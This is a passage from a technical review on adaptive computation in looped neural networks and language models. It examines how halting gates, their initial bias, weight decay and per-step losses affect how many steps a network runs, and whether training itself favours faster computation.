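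They had good reason to add this minimum. In an earlier run without it, which also gave each step a few extra weights of its own, the gate stopped using the second of the three steps, and that step's loss rose to about 10. Guessing evenly among all the tokens in the vocabulary would give 11.9, so the step could barely predict text. The third step still took the second step's output as input, so training continued to shape the second step's state but hardly trained it to predict text itself. With the minimum weight, the second step's loss stayed low. The collapse in the earlier run also shows that the feedback doesn't necessarily move the network towards either less or more computation, since the gate kept using both the first and third steps.

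In the two-step model, if a step has a halting probability of 0.01, an ε of 0.05 raises its weight from 0.01 to 0.0345, which gives it more than three times as much training. The slope for the gate shrinks by only 5 percent, so the gate can still choose one step almost every time. The minimum weight keeps the other step good enough for the gate to return to it if the losses change.

Other remedies break the feedback completely. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* gives each step a fixed weight during training and chooses the stopping rule afterwards. Marchenko and colleagues broke the feedback in their second reinforcement learning run by blocking the gradient to the gate. They also suggest weighting all steps equally at first and letting the gate set the weights later, but they did not test this.

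A step can get too little training even without a learned gate. Marchenko and colleagues propose a rule that trains each token only at the first step that predicts it correctly, or at the last step if none does. They expect that in a new three-step model, most tokens the first step gets wrong would be assigned to the third, because the second would rarely predict them correctly either. The second step would then get too little training to improve. Their proposed solution, also untested, is to use two steps for the first half of training and then add the third.

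### Pressure towards whichever step is better

This suggests that training favours whichever step does best on the objective at the time. Early on, that can be the first step, because a network may learn to give a useful answer after one application of its block before it learns to use several. Training then favours what the network learns quickly, which is not necessarily what it computes quickly. The network can get stuck with a short computation if the feedback leaves the later steps with too little training signal to become useful. Gradient descent would then have produced a fast solution without a penalty on computation, but only because the network learned that solution first.

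One could test this by first training a looped network on only the fourth step's loss, so that this step has the lowest loss, and then switching on a gate that starts with equal probabilities and has no entropy bonus. If the feedback alone drives the gate, it should collapse onto the fourth step. If the gate moved to the first step while the fourth still had the lower loss, that would be evidence of native speed pressure.

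## The gate's starting value and weight decay

A halting gate's logit is usually close to zero before training, so the gate gives a probability of about 0.5 of stopping after each step. This makes early stops more likely than late ones, and the network takes about two steps on average. A network that takes few steps at the end of training may therefore just have stayed near its starting point. Weight decay can also pull the gate back towards that point during training.

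### What an untrained gate does

In ACT, two outputs of 0.5 add up to 1, so the network stops after the second step and averages the two steps equally. In PonderNet and Ouro, a gate with the same outputs stops the network after step 1 half of the time, after step 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. With a limit of four steps, the halting distribution is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and its mean is 1.875. Raising the limit to 18 steps only raises the mean to just below 2.

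Designers can change the gate's starting value by setting its bias, the constant term in its logit. The table assumes the rest of the logit is zero.

| Bias | Gate output | Steps run by ACT | Four-step halting distribution | Mean of the four-step distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.73 | 2 | 73%, 20%, 5%, 2% | 1.36 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 1.88 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 9 | 12%, 11%, 9%, 68% | 3.34 |
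| −3 | 0.05 | 21 | 5%, 5%, 4%, 86% | 3.72 |

Since the halting distribution also weights the losses, an untrained gate with no bias gives half of the total loss weight to step 1 and an eighth to step 4. The formula for fixed geometric priors in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* gives the same weighting over four steps when the prior's parameter is 0.5. With a learned gate, this preference for early steps follows from multiplying probabilities of one half, without a designer having to choose it.

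Marchenko and colleagues used a gate with no bias, so its logit is just a weighted sum of its 2,048 inputs. If the weights start with the same standard deviation as the rest of the model's (0.02) and the inputs are about 1 in size, the logit typically lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and the gate's output between 0.29 and 0.71. The number of steps then varies between tokens at the start of training, but the average is still about two. The early training runs that collapsed onto step 1 therefore began from a distribution that already favoured step 1.

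### Networks that stay at a few steps

Graves started the gate with a bias of +1 towards stopping in all his experiments, to avoid long computations early in training. His networks still took two steps at first, but the first step had 73 percent of the weight instead of 50. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov argues that the bias should be negative for tasks that need many steps. He proposes −3, so that the network starts by running every step and learns to stop earlier. Figurnov and colleagues had used the same value in 2016, so that the last layers of their image-recognition network would get some training.

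Sapunov compared biases of 0 and −3 on his Sudoku task, with no penalty on computation. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved for each set of random starting weights.

| Memory tokens | Bias 0 | Bias −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3, 2.7, 4.7 | 2.3, 2.6, 2.7 |
| 8 | 7.3, 3.3, 4.1 | 56.6, 57.7, 57.9 |
| 16 | 50.0, 50.6, 3.6 | 57.7, 56.5, 56.6 |
| 32 | 3.6, 57.2, 4.4 | 57.4, 57.4, 54.4 |
| 64 | 40.5 | 56.7, 54.9, 4.5 |

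With a bias of 0, only 4 of the 13 networks learned the task. Three of the nine failures had no memory tokens, and networks without them failed with either bias, so the starting value can explain at most six of the failures. All six of those networks succeeded when Sapunov started the bias at −3, and three of the four that had succeeded at 0 did clearly better. Still, one network with 64 memory tokens failed at −3, as did one of three with 4 memory tokens.

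Sapunov believes that a bias of +1 would cause the same failures as 0, which is plausible, but his tables contain no runs with +1. Graves's networks started at +1 and still learned to take many steps, for example about one per digit in addition. Starting with few steps therefore does not always prevent a network from learning to take many. It may do so mainly when a few extra steps bring no benefit until the network has learned to use many.

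ACT makes such a trap more likely because it does not run the steps after the stopping point. The gradient compares each step only with the last one that ran, so if a network stops after two steps, the gradient contains no information about what a tenth could do. Even when the gate's outputs fall far enough for a third step to run, that step may enter the average with a weight of only about 1 percent. With a gate bias of −3 and a limit of 18 steps, each of the first 17 steps starts with a weight of about 5 percent and the last with 19 percent. Ouro runs all four steps during training, so its gate's gradient always includes a comparison with the later steps, though an untrained gate gives them little weight.

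Sapunov also recorded the gradient that reached the gate. With a bias of 0, every network started at two steps and reached five to seven by update 3,000. In the networks that later learned the task, the size of the gate's gradient jumped at some point by a factor of 10 to 45. In those that failed, it stayed below 0.04 for all 60,000 updates. The jump may not have caused the success, because the gate's gradient depends on how much the steps differ and would also grow if the block had just learned to make later steps useful.

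To check whether his unusual method of keeping the network's values in range caused the trap, Sapunov replaced it with a standard one in a network with 16 memory tokens and a bias of 0. That network solved no puzzles and stayed at 3.5 steps, while the original version had solved 50.6 percent. The other results varied so much with the random starting weights that one run cannot show that the standard method makes the trap worse. The failed network also hardly used its memory tokens. None of its attention heads, the parts that select which tokens to read, gave them more than 16 percent of its attention, while one head in the best network gave them 34 percent. The short computation may therefore have been partly a result of the network's failure to learn the task, and not only a cause of it.

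The failed networks had started at two steps, so their short computations are not evidence that training favors speed. The small gradient in the failed runs suggests that further steps made little difference to the loss. Even so, the networks settled at several steps instead of moving towards one.

The reason a bias of −3 helps is unclear, because the four networks with a phased-in penalty dropped from 18 steps to between five and seven almost at once, before the penalty could matter. The three with more than 8 memory tokens then climbed to between 10 and 15 steps during the phase-in, but the one with 8 stayed low for nearly a full pass through the training data (about 15,000 updates). Sapunov suggests that the three climbed because the growing penalty changed the balance of benefits and drawbacks. But in Graves's equation the penalty always pushes towards stopping earlier, so something else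 must have lengthened the computation.

One possible explanation is that the bias was still close to −3, because Adam can hardly move a single parameter in ten updates. Nearly all the rise in the logit must have come from the gate's many weights and from changes in the states they multiply. When further training changes the states, that contribution can disappear, and the logit falls back towards −3, which makes the computation long. In a network with a bias of 0, it would fall back to 0, which gives two steps. Plotting the bias and the rest of the logit separately would show whether this happened.

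### How weight decay can shorten the computation

Weight decay can shorten a network's computation even when nothing in training rewards speed. This is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose weight decay applies to all of the gate's parameters and the task loss does not move them. At each update, every parameter shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηω, where η is the learning rate and ω is the strength of the decay. After k updates at a constant learning rate, a bias that started at b₀ is

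b₀(1 − ηω)^k.

The gate's weights shrink in the same way. If the states they multiply stay about the same size, the whole logit approaches zero and the gate's output approaches 0.5. A gate whose output starts below 0.5 therefore stops sooner as the weights shrink.

Over a long training run, weight decay can greatly reduce the number of steps. In Sapunov's schedule, the learning rate starts at 0.0003 and falls over about 60,000 updates. If it falls smoothly to zero, weight decay of 0.01 would by itself move a bias of −3 to −2.74, and ACT would run 17 steps instead of 18. A decay of 0.1 would move the bias to −1.22, and ACT would run only five steps. Sapunov used both strengths in experiments on a smaller dataset but does not state the strength for his main runs. His successful networks with 8 to 32 memory tokens and no penalty on computation still ended at 15.5 to 18 steps, so the task loss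 must have outweighed any decay in those networks.

Weight decay has a negligible effect in a short run. Yu and colleagues started their gate at −2 and trained it together with the model for 2,500 updates with a decay of 0.1. On its own, the decay would have moved the bias to about −1.94 and the mean of the halting distribution from 3.34 steps to 3.31. The 600 updates of the gate-only stage that followed would have moved the bias by another 0.01. Weight decay therefore cannot explain why their models selected earlier steps after that stage.

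The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. Sapunov used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, and so did Yu and colleagues. A steady gradient, even a weak one, moves the bias by about η per update. At a bias of −3, a decay of 0.1 moves it by 0.3η, so a consistent gradient from the task loss outweighs the decay. When the steps have the same loss and the gradient disappears, only the decay moves the bias. Weight decay therefore has the most influence when one would look for native speed pressure.

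In ordinary gradient descent, weight decay can rival the ponder cost in pushing a network towards earlier stopping. Figurnov and colleagues used a decay of 0.0001 and started the gates' biases at −3. If the decay applied to those biases, it initially pushed each one up with a slope of 0.0003. With τ at 0.001, the ponder cost contributes a slope of only 0.000045 at that point, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. At a bias of −1, the ponder cost is stronger, at 0.0002 against 0.0001. The number of layers used responded strongly to τ, so the ponder cost clearly had its own effect. But if weight decay applies to the biases, setting τ to zero would still leave a push towards earlier stopping.

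Weight decay does not always shorten computation, however, because it lowers the output of a gate that is above 0.5, which can lengthen the computation. In ACT, a gate that has collapsed onto the first step, always outputting more than 0.99 there, gets no gradient from the task loss or the ponder cost. Weight decay still shrinks its logit, and once the logit falls below about 4.6, a second step runs and the gradient returns.

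This difference allows a test. An experimenter could train networks with no computation penalty on a task where stopping at any step works equally well. Some gates would start at −3 and others at +3, with and without weight decay on the gate. Native speed pressure should shorten the computation from both starting points, with or without weight decay, whereas weight decay should bring both groups to about two steps.

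No published experiment appears to have varied weight decay on a halting gate alone. Sapunov's two experiments on the smaller dataset come closest. One used a weight decay of 0.01 and no ponder cost, while the other used a weight decay of 0.1 and a phased-in ponder cost, so the two effects cannot be separated. He reports only accuracy for these experiments. When Marchenko and colleagues converted an existing language model into a looped one, they applied weight decay only to the attention and feed-forward layers and to some optional added weights, so it could not have acted directly on the gate.

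*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) reports a similar effect in networks made of logical operations such as AND and OR. In these networks, a weight near zero gives an operation an output of about 0.5, which is neither true nor false. Weight decay pushed outputs towards 0.5 and made the finished network less accurate, so it was switched off. This supports the first half of the derivation, that decay moves a sigmoid's output towards 0.5, but these networks do not learn how many steps to run.

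### Moving the neutral point

Weight decay still pulls the gate towards the halting distribution 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 if the gate gives the probability of continuing instead of stopping. A logit of zero then gives a probability of 0.5 for continuing, which leaves 0.5 for stopping.

A fixed offset that training cannot change does move the neutral point. For a uniform distribution over four steps, the gate has to output 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 after the first three. No single bias can produce this, since the outputs differ, but one can define the gate's output after step n as

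σ(z_n − log(T − n)),

where z_n is the learned logit and T is the step limit. When z_n is zero, this gives exactly those values, so an untrained gate starts at a mean of 2.5 steps, and weight decay pulls it back there. With a limit of 18, the neutral mean would be 9.5 steps instead of about 2. If the number of steps after training moved with the offset on a task where the steps tie, the earlier stopping would come from the way the designer defined the gate.

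*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) has a uniform neutral point for another reason. It gives each step a score and turns all the scores into weights at once with a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the step's score. Equal scores give equal weights, so no step starts with an advantage. But the network has to run every step before it knows any of the weights. Figurnov and colleagues point out that ACT, unlike a softmax, can also add up its average as it goes, without storing the output of every step.

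## Early-exit models and losses at every step

The gates described so far are trained together with the network they stop. Many models have no such gate and stop by a simple rule, for example as soon as confidence in a prediction is high enough. The rule saves computation only if early layers or steps give good answers, so designers often apply a loss to each layer or step during training. Such a loss can shorten the computation even though it has no term for the number of steps.

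### Stopping without a trained gate

Early examples come from image recognition. *BranchyNet* trains all its classifiers together on a weighted sum of their losses. On handwritten digits, 94 percent of the images left at the first exit, with no loss of accuracy. On small photographs, 41 percent left a 110-layer network at the first exit, and accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.2 percent. Giving the early classifiers more weight also made the later ones more accurate, so rewarding early answers doesn't have to harm the full computation. In 2019, Kaya and colleagues introduced Shallow-Deep Networks, which also attach classifiers to intermediate layers. They used the name "overthinking" for cases where an earlier layer gives a better answer than the last one.

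Later work applied early exit to language models. CALM (2022) lets a token leave the stack of layers early based on one of three signals listed in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*: a high probability for the most probable next token, a state that has nearly stopped changing, or the output of a small trained classifier. LayerSkip (2024) combines early exit with a method in which the early layers draft several tokens and the full model checks them.

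Looped models can use similar rules. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) describes Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters and no gate. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers then runs once per step, and two more layers produce the prediction. During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of steps at random, with a mean of 32, and calculated the loss only on the output after the last step. The trained model can stop processing a token once two successive steps give almost the same prediction (a KL divergence below 0.0005).

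### How a loss on every step rewards speed

Suppose every step has its own loss, and the weights w_1, w_2 and so on add up to 1. Suppose also that the loss is a until the network finds the answer and zero from then on. If it finds the answer at step k, the total loss is

a(w_1 + … + w_(k−1)).

Finding the answer one step later adds a·w_k to the training loss. If two networks are equally accurate at the last step, the one that finds the answer sooner therefore has a lower loss. Gradient descent favours the faster network, even though the loss has no term for the number of steps.

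This pressure can be far stronger than a typical compute penalty. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* uses problems in arithmetic modulo 23, so a uniform guess over the 23 possible answers has a loss of log 23, or about 3.14. With six equally weighted steps, each step of delay adds 0.52 to the loss, about 500 times the penalty that shortened computation in Sapunov's Sudoku networks by a third. With geometric weights and a λ_p of 0.3, the first step of delay adds 0.94, the second 0.66 and the fifth 0.23. These figures apply while the early answers are no better than chance, and they shrink as those answers improve.

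A loss on every step trains a network to reach the right answer sooner, but unlike a penalty on computation, it doesn't reward stopping. If a network has the right answer after step 2, its loss is no higher if it continues to step 6. It needs an exit rule to run fewer steps.

Random step counts have a similar effect. Huginn's training draws the number of steps at random, so its average loss is also a weighted sum of the losses at each step, weighted by the probability of drawing that step count. By the formula Geiping and colleagues give, fewer than 1 percent of draws are five steps or fewer, so having the answer that early lowers the average loss very little. But an answer that first appears at step 40 comes too late for roughly three quarters of the draws.

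*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* shows how much the weights matter. It compares three networks trained with equal weights and three trained with geometric weights, using a λ_p of 0.3, under two exit rules applied after training. One rule stopped every problem at the same step. The other, a confidence rule, stopped once the best answer's score exceeded the second best's by a set margin. The table shows the average number of steps needed to solve a given share of the problems, along with the results for gates trained together with the network. A dash means that the networks did not reach that accuracy.

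| Loss weights or prior | What determines the stop | 95% right | 98% right | 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same step for every problem | 4.50 | 6.00 | – |
| Equal | Confidence rule | 2.19 | 2.66 | – |
| Equal | Linear gate, trained jointly | 4.49 | 4.49 | – |
| Equal | Two-layer gate, trained jointly | 4.30 | – | – |
| Early steps favoured | Same step for every problem | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
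| Early steps favoured | Confidence rule | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Early steps favoured | Linear gate, trained jointly | 2.80 | – | – |
| Early steps favoured | Two-layer gate, trained jointly | 3.58 | – | – |

The rows where every problem stops at the same step give the cleanest comparison, because they involve neither a gate nor a confidence threshold. Changing only the loss weights reduced the number of steps needed for 95 percent accuracy from 4.50 to 2.50. The size of the effect is uncertain, with three networks of each kind and a standard deviation of about 0.7 steps, but its direction matches the calculation. The confidence rule roughly halved both numbers because it let easy problems stop before hard ones. With either set of weights, predictions stayed uncertain for more steps on problems with more operations.

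Equal loss weights already reward early answers, so these results don't show how long the computation would be without that reward. Measuring this would require a network trained only on the loss at the sixth step, which the paper does not include.

The weights also matter less when there is little computation to cut. The paper repeated the comparison on parity, with lists of up to 40 bits. Under the confidence rule, networks with equal weights got 99.6 percent right in 1.30 steps on average, and those with early weights got 99.0 percent right in 1.24. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

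### Why the jointly trained gates needed more steps

With equal weights, the linear gates needed about twice as many steps as the confidence rule to reach 95 percent. The gates may have stopped at the wrong steps, or the answers at the available steps may have been worse.

To separate these explanations, *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* froze the trained networks, so that their states and answers at each step did not change, and trained new gates on top. On networks trained with fixed weights, the new gates stopped early and came close to the accuracy of the last step, so even a simple gate can learn a good exit rule. On networks originally trained together with a gate, the new gates did no better than the old ones, so the problem lies mainly in the states.

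The accuracy at the last step supports the same conclusion. One network trained jointly with a gate got only 76.1 percent of the problems right when it ran all six steps, so better stopping times could do little to help it. A network trained with the corresponding fixed weights got 100 percent right after six steps, and also when the confidence rule stopped it after an average of 1.26 steps.

A likely reason is that a learned gate can remove the pressure to answer early. On a hard problem, the gate can move most of the loss weight to step 5, so that wrong answers at steps 2 to 4 add almost nothing to the loss. The gates in these experiments did put more probability on later steps for harder problems. With fixed weights, a wrong answer at step 2 counts as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. This would explain why the answers came late, but not why some networks remained inaccurate at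 every step, which may be due to the feedback between gate and steps. The gated networks also had a KL term in their loss that the others lacked, so the gate wasn't the only difference.

*Practice Makes Fluent* (2026) avoids the problem by blocking the gradient from the gate to the rest of its looped model, so the gate's loss does not affect the states. It trains the model's early predictions to match the final prediction of a frozen copy. A separate loss trains the gate and includes an explicit penalty on depth, which favours the earlier exit when two steps agree about equally well with the final prediction. The loss on the early predictions has no such penalty.

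In large models, the advantage of simple rules over trained gates is much smaller. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* compared Ouro's gate with the best simple rule on six benchmarks, for both model sizes. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer steps in seven, but it did both in only three. Which method saves more steps can also depend on how one sets the thresholds. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* compared Ouro's gate with a small classifier that predicts whether the answer will still change. The gate saved more steps when thresholds only had to keep the measured loss of accuracy within one percentage point, but the classifier saved more when a statistical upper bound on that loss also had to stay within one point. Even then, the classifier showed no clear advantage over checking how much the prediction had changed since the previous step.

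### Networks trained only on their final output

Ordinary language models are trained with a loss only on the last layer's prediction. A bias toward speed could show only in whether they do the useful computation in early layers or spread it over all the available layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later computation. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers computed, including for later tokens. Skipping one in the second half still changed the current prediction but hardly affected later tokens. When they read predictions directly from intermediate states, these began to approach the final prediction around the middle of the model.

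The second half therefore mostly refines a prediction. This refinement still lowers the loss by bringing the predicted probabilities closer to the right ones, so it need not reflect a tendency to finish early. Later layers also have less effect because each layer adds its output to a running total, and as the total grows, an addition of the same size changes it less. Training could compensate with larger weights in the later layers, but weight decay discourages that.

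Comparing models of different depth gives better evidence about whether a model finishes its computation as early as it can. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. If the deeper model finished as soon as it could, its early layers should have matched the shallower model's layers one for one, leaving the extra layers at the end. The deeper model seems to do the same kind of computation in smaller steps.

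*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found a similar pattern across Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had more layers doing substantial work, but the proportion of such layers stayed about the same. This is hard to reconcile with a strong native speed pressure. A weak one remains possible, because the extra layers may have lowered the loss slightly, in which case the faster and slower solutions did not have equal loss.

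Studies agree less on whether these models use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this as mathematics problems became more difficult or as questions required linking more facts, and Hu and colleagues also found none. But *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that models used more layers to combine information from different tokens as chains of reasoning grew longer. The effect was strongest in models fine-tuned on the task without any constraint to preserve their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues also found that later stages of a calculation used deeper layers in small models they trained from scratch on mathematics. These models used more of their depth on the answers when the training loss excluded the questions, whose wording is largely unpredictable. The choice of which tokens to include in the loss can therefore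 affect how a network uses its layers, even when the loss applies only to the network's final output.

Which layers seem to matter also depends on the measure. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes early layers as predicting frequent tokens and later layers as refining those predictions using the context. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and found that the early ones mattered most for the probability of given text, while the middle and later ones were essential for reasoning and for writing answers. Kaplan's early-exit models, which matched most tokens but failed most of the mathematics problems, fit this pattern.

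### When looped language models settle

Looped language models appear to finish much sooner. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) recorded when each token's most probable prediction stopped changing in eight such models. In six of them, including all four Ouro models, 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens settled at the first step. In Huginn, only 33 percent did, and reaching 90 percent took 8 to 11 steps.

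Counting layers instead of steps removes much of this difference. After one step, the smaller Ouro model has run 24 layers, while Huginn has run only 8, including those outside the loop. Huginn's 8 to 11 steps amount to 36 to 48 layers. The smaller Ouro model typically reached 90 percent after two or three steps, or 48 to 72 layers. An answer at the first step may therefore mean only that a few dozen layers are enough for most tokens. It doesn't show that the losses on early steps, or gradient descent itself, compressed a longer computation.

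Computation can also remain useful after a model settles on a token. In the six early-settling models, 73 to 88 percent of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the most probable token was fixed. Olszowiec and colleagues also tested how well each step predicted the next token of the prompt. The original Ouro models did best at step 3 or 4, close to the four steps used in training. Two extra steps lowered their accuracy, from 60.5 to 58.0 percent in the smaller model. The versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning did best at the first or second step on most datasets. Only Huginn improved steadily. The difficulty of mathematics problems barely affected how soon any of the models settled, unlike in the small networks trained on modular arithmetic.

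### Gates that predict whether the answer is right

A gate can also learn to predict whether the current answer is correct. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and visual puzzles. After each step, the gate estimates two values between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. The target for halting is 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Before the step limit, the target for continuing is the larger of the gate's two estimates after the next step. Training on an example ends when the halting estimate is higher than the continuing one.

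These targets include no penalty for taking more steps. If the answer is already correct and will still be correct after the next step, both targets are ideally 1, and small errors in the estimates determine whether the network stops. A penalty of 0.01 per step would lower the target for continuing to 0.99, so halting would have the higher target. Wang and colleagues instead encouraged longer computation by setting a random minimum number of steps for some examples.

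The average number of steps stayed low even with a higher limit, and accuracy was close to that of networks that always ran to the limit. However, each step has its own loss on the answer and its own weight update, so the low average is not clear evidence of native speed pressure. The gradient also stops at the boundary between steps, so each update rewards only a better answer at that step and gives no credit for preparing a later success. This makes the pressure towards early answers more direct than in a network where the gradient flows back through all the steps.

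The Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler alternative introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), drops the estimate for continuing. Its gate learns to predict only whether the current answer is right, and training moves on to another example once the predicted probability exceeds one half. Accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles was 87.4 percent, compared with 86.1 percent when the gate estimated both values. This objective has no time penalty either. The preference for stopping early comes from the exit rule, which accepts the first answer that is probably right, even if a later one would be more reliable.

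Weight decay is unlikely to explain early stopping here, even though Jolicoeur-Martineau used strong weight decay. The threshold for stopping is a logit of zero, and decay alone can move the logit toward zero but not past it.

Stopping early also improved accuracy on new puzzles, a benefit that the gradient does not measure. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the option to stop, this accuracy fell significantly, probably because training spent too long on the same examples. In testing, both models ran all 16 steps regardless of the gate's output. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a later analysis of the model by Wang and colleagues, points out that this can add unnecessary steps after the network has solved a puzzle.

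A loss on every step doesn't guarantee that the network finishes within the step limit. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained Tiny Recursive Models for 512 steps instead of 16 on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles. Training had rewarded answers only within the first 16 steps. With the extra steps, the share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2 to 87.5 percent in one model and from 74.4 to 91.9 percent in the other, so more than two thirds of the apparent failures at step 16 were unfinished computations. In the first model, half of the puzzles solved late took more than 62 steps. On the puzzles solved late, the model's state was still changing strongly at step 16 and settled only after the model had found the solution.

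## Predicted steps and steps actually run

Papers on looped language models often measure computation by the expected number of steps, which is the mean of the halting distribution. But an exit rule determines how many steps the network actually runs, and that number can stay the same or rise while the mean falls. A falling mean is therefore weak evidence that training favours speed.

### How an average of 3.7 becomes eight steps

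In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan give the example of a token in a model limited to eight steps. The gate gives it a probability of 0.33 of stopping after step 1, 0.15 after step 2 and 0.18 after step 8, with the remaining 0.34 spread over steps 3 to 7. The average is 3.7 steps. Under the threshold rule that Ouro also uses, a threshold of 0.9 makes the token run all eight steps, because the probabilities through step 7 add up to only 0.82. With a threshold of 0.3, the same token stops after step 1.

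Under a 90 percent rule, any token with more than 10 percent of its probability on the last step runs for the maximum number of steps, even if its average predicted step count is low. Suppose a gate puts all its probability on step 4, and further training moves 80 percent of it to step 1 and 20 percent to step 8, the last step. The predicted average falls from 4 steps to 2.4, but the network now runs eight steps instead of four.

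PonderNet avoids this problem by randomly sampling the step at which it halts, so the average number of steps run over many tokens matches the expected number. The quality of the answer at the selected step still depends on the training loss.

### A loss on the blend or on every step

Wu and colleagues trained looped language models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using PonderNet's gate and a geometric prior with a mean of 3.11 steps. They compared two losses. The mixture loss blends the states from all eight steps into one,

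s̄ = Σ p_n s_n,

and scores only the prediction that the final layers make from s̄. The per-step loss is PonderNet's own, Σ p_n L_n, which scores a separate prediction from every state. Both add the same KL term with weight β.

With the mixture loss, the gate's outputs are mixing weights. Suppose two steps produce the states (2, 0) and (0, 2), each with a weight of one half. The final layers then learn to use the blend (1, 1) and may be unable to use either state alone. Every token may need step 8 even if that step's weight is only 0.18, so the weight does not mean that 18 percent of tokens need it.

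To test this, Wu and colleagues ran all eight steps but gave the final layers only the last state. For the mixture models, the loss rose by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte of text, which is most of the 0.24 difference between their smallest and largest models. For the per-step models, it changed by at most 0.001.

The next table gives the predicted steps, the steps each token ran, and the steps a batch of 32 texts ran. A dash means the number was not measured.

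| Loss | Parameters | Exit threshold | Predicted | Run per token | Run per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, β = 0.01 | 140M | 90% | 3.81 | 7.86 | – |
| Mixture, β = 0.01 | 370M | 90% | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 (calculated) |
| Mixture, β = 0.01 | 770M | 90% | 3.63 | 7.67 | – |
| Mixture, β = 0.01 | 1.3B | 90% | 3.61 | 7.61 | – |
| Per-step, β = 0.1 | 140M | 30% | 4.33 | 3.11 | 4.71 |
| Per-step, β = 0.1 | 370M | 30% | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |
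| Per-step, β = 0.1 | 770M | 30% | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 |

The mixture models predicted fewer steps than the per-step models but ran more than twice as many. Part of this difference comes from their different thresholds. A lower threshold makes the mixture models stop early, but they then predict badly. At 370 million parameters, a 50 percent threshold cut the steps to 3.02 and raised the loss from 1.081 to 1.276. A model of the same size without a gate, trained with random numbers of steps and then run for three, had a loss of 1.108. PonderNet's random draw brought the steps down to the predicted average, but the loss was 1.297.

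The threshold matters just as much for the per-step models. The 370M model predicted 4.07 steps but ran 4.98 under a 70 percent rule and 1.62 under a 5 percent rule.

The prior does not explain why the mixture models ran so long, because a gate that copied it exactly would reach a cumulative halting probability of 90 percent at step 6. Training therefore moved probability to the end of the distribution, although the average stayed below four steps.

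*recAMPLIFY* (2026) introduces looped models of protein sequences, one of which averages 3.57 steps, equivalent to about 33 layers. But the evaluation blends the states from all the permitted steps, so the paper presents the average as a description of what the gate learned, not as a measured reduction in computation.

### When the push towards early stopping is weak

The per-step models in the table had a fairly strong prior. Wu and colleagues also trained them with β at 0.01, which gave their most useful result on whether training shortens computation by itself. The penalty at that setting was only about 0.003 per step, by the formula for geometric priors.

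In a 140M model, the expected number of steps rose during training from about 3.0 to 4.87 after 1,500 updates, 5.09 after 4,000 and 5.55 after 9,000, which was less than halfway through. By then the prior, whose mean is 3.11, was acting to lower the number. Weight decay is an unlikely cause of the increase, because it applied only to the hidden weight matrices and would in any case have pushed the gate towards two steps.

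At 370 million parameters, the trained models still ran 6.2 to 6.5 steps under a rule that stops a token once its cumulative halting probability reaches 5 percent. At least 95 percent of a token's halting probability therefore falls at or after the step where it stops, so the average predicted number of steps must have been at least 5.97. The paper gives 5.07 for this size, which presumably comes from an earlier point in training.

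The later steps had a much lower loss in these models, so this increase does not show a preference for slow computation. But the experiments that varied both the loss and the weight of the prior show that a faster solution was available. The table gives the loss of the 370M models when every token ran a fixed number of steps. Most rows are averages over three runs.

| Training | β | Charge per step | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 8 steps |
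|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1.610 | 1.277 | 1.184 | 1.081 |
| Mixture | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.608 | 1.276 | 1.159 | 1.081 |
| Mixture | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.642 | 1.275 | 1.153 | 1.081 |
| Per-step | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1.430 | 1.251 | 1.182 | 1.092 |
| Per-step | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.158 | 1.094 | 1.088 | 1.087 |
| Per-step | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.123 | 1.096 | 1.094 | 1.094 |
| No gate | – | – | 1.221 | 1.108 | 1.091 | 1.088 |

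With β at 0.1, the per-step model was about as good after three steps as the model with β at 0.01 was after eight. Its loss was lower at every number of steps in the table, though only slightly at eight. If both models used the same halting distribution for every token, the faster one would have a lower training loss even under the weak prior. As on Sudoku without a ponder cost, gradient descent failed to find a faster solution that was no less accurate, even though training here included a small penalty on computation.

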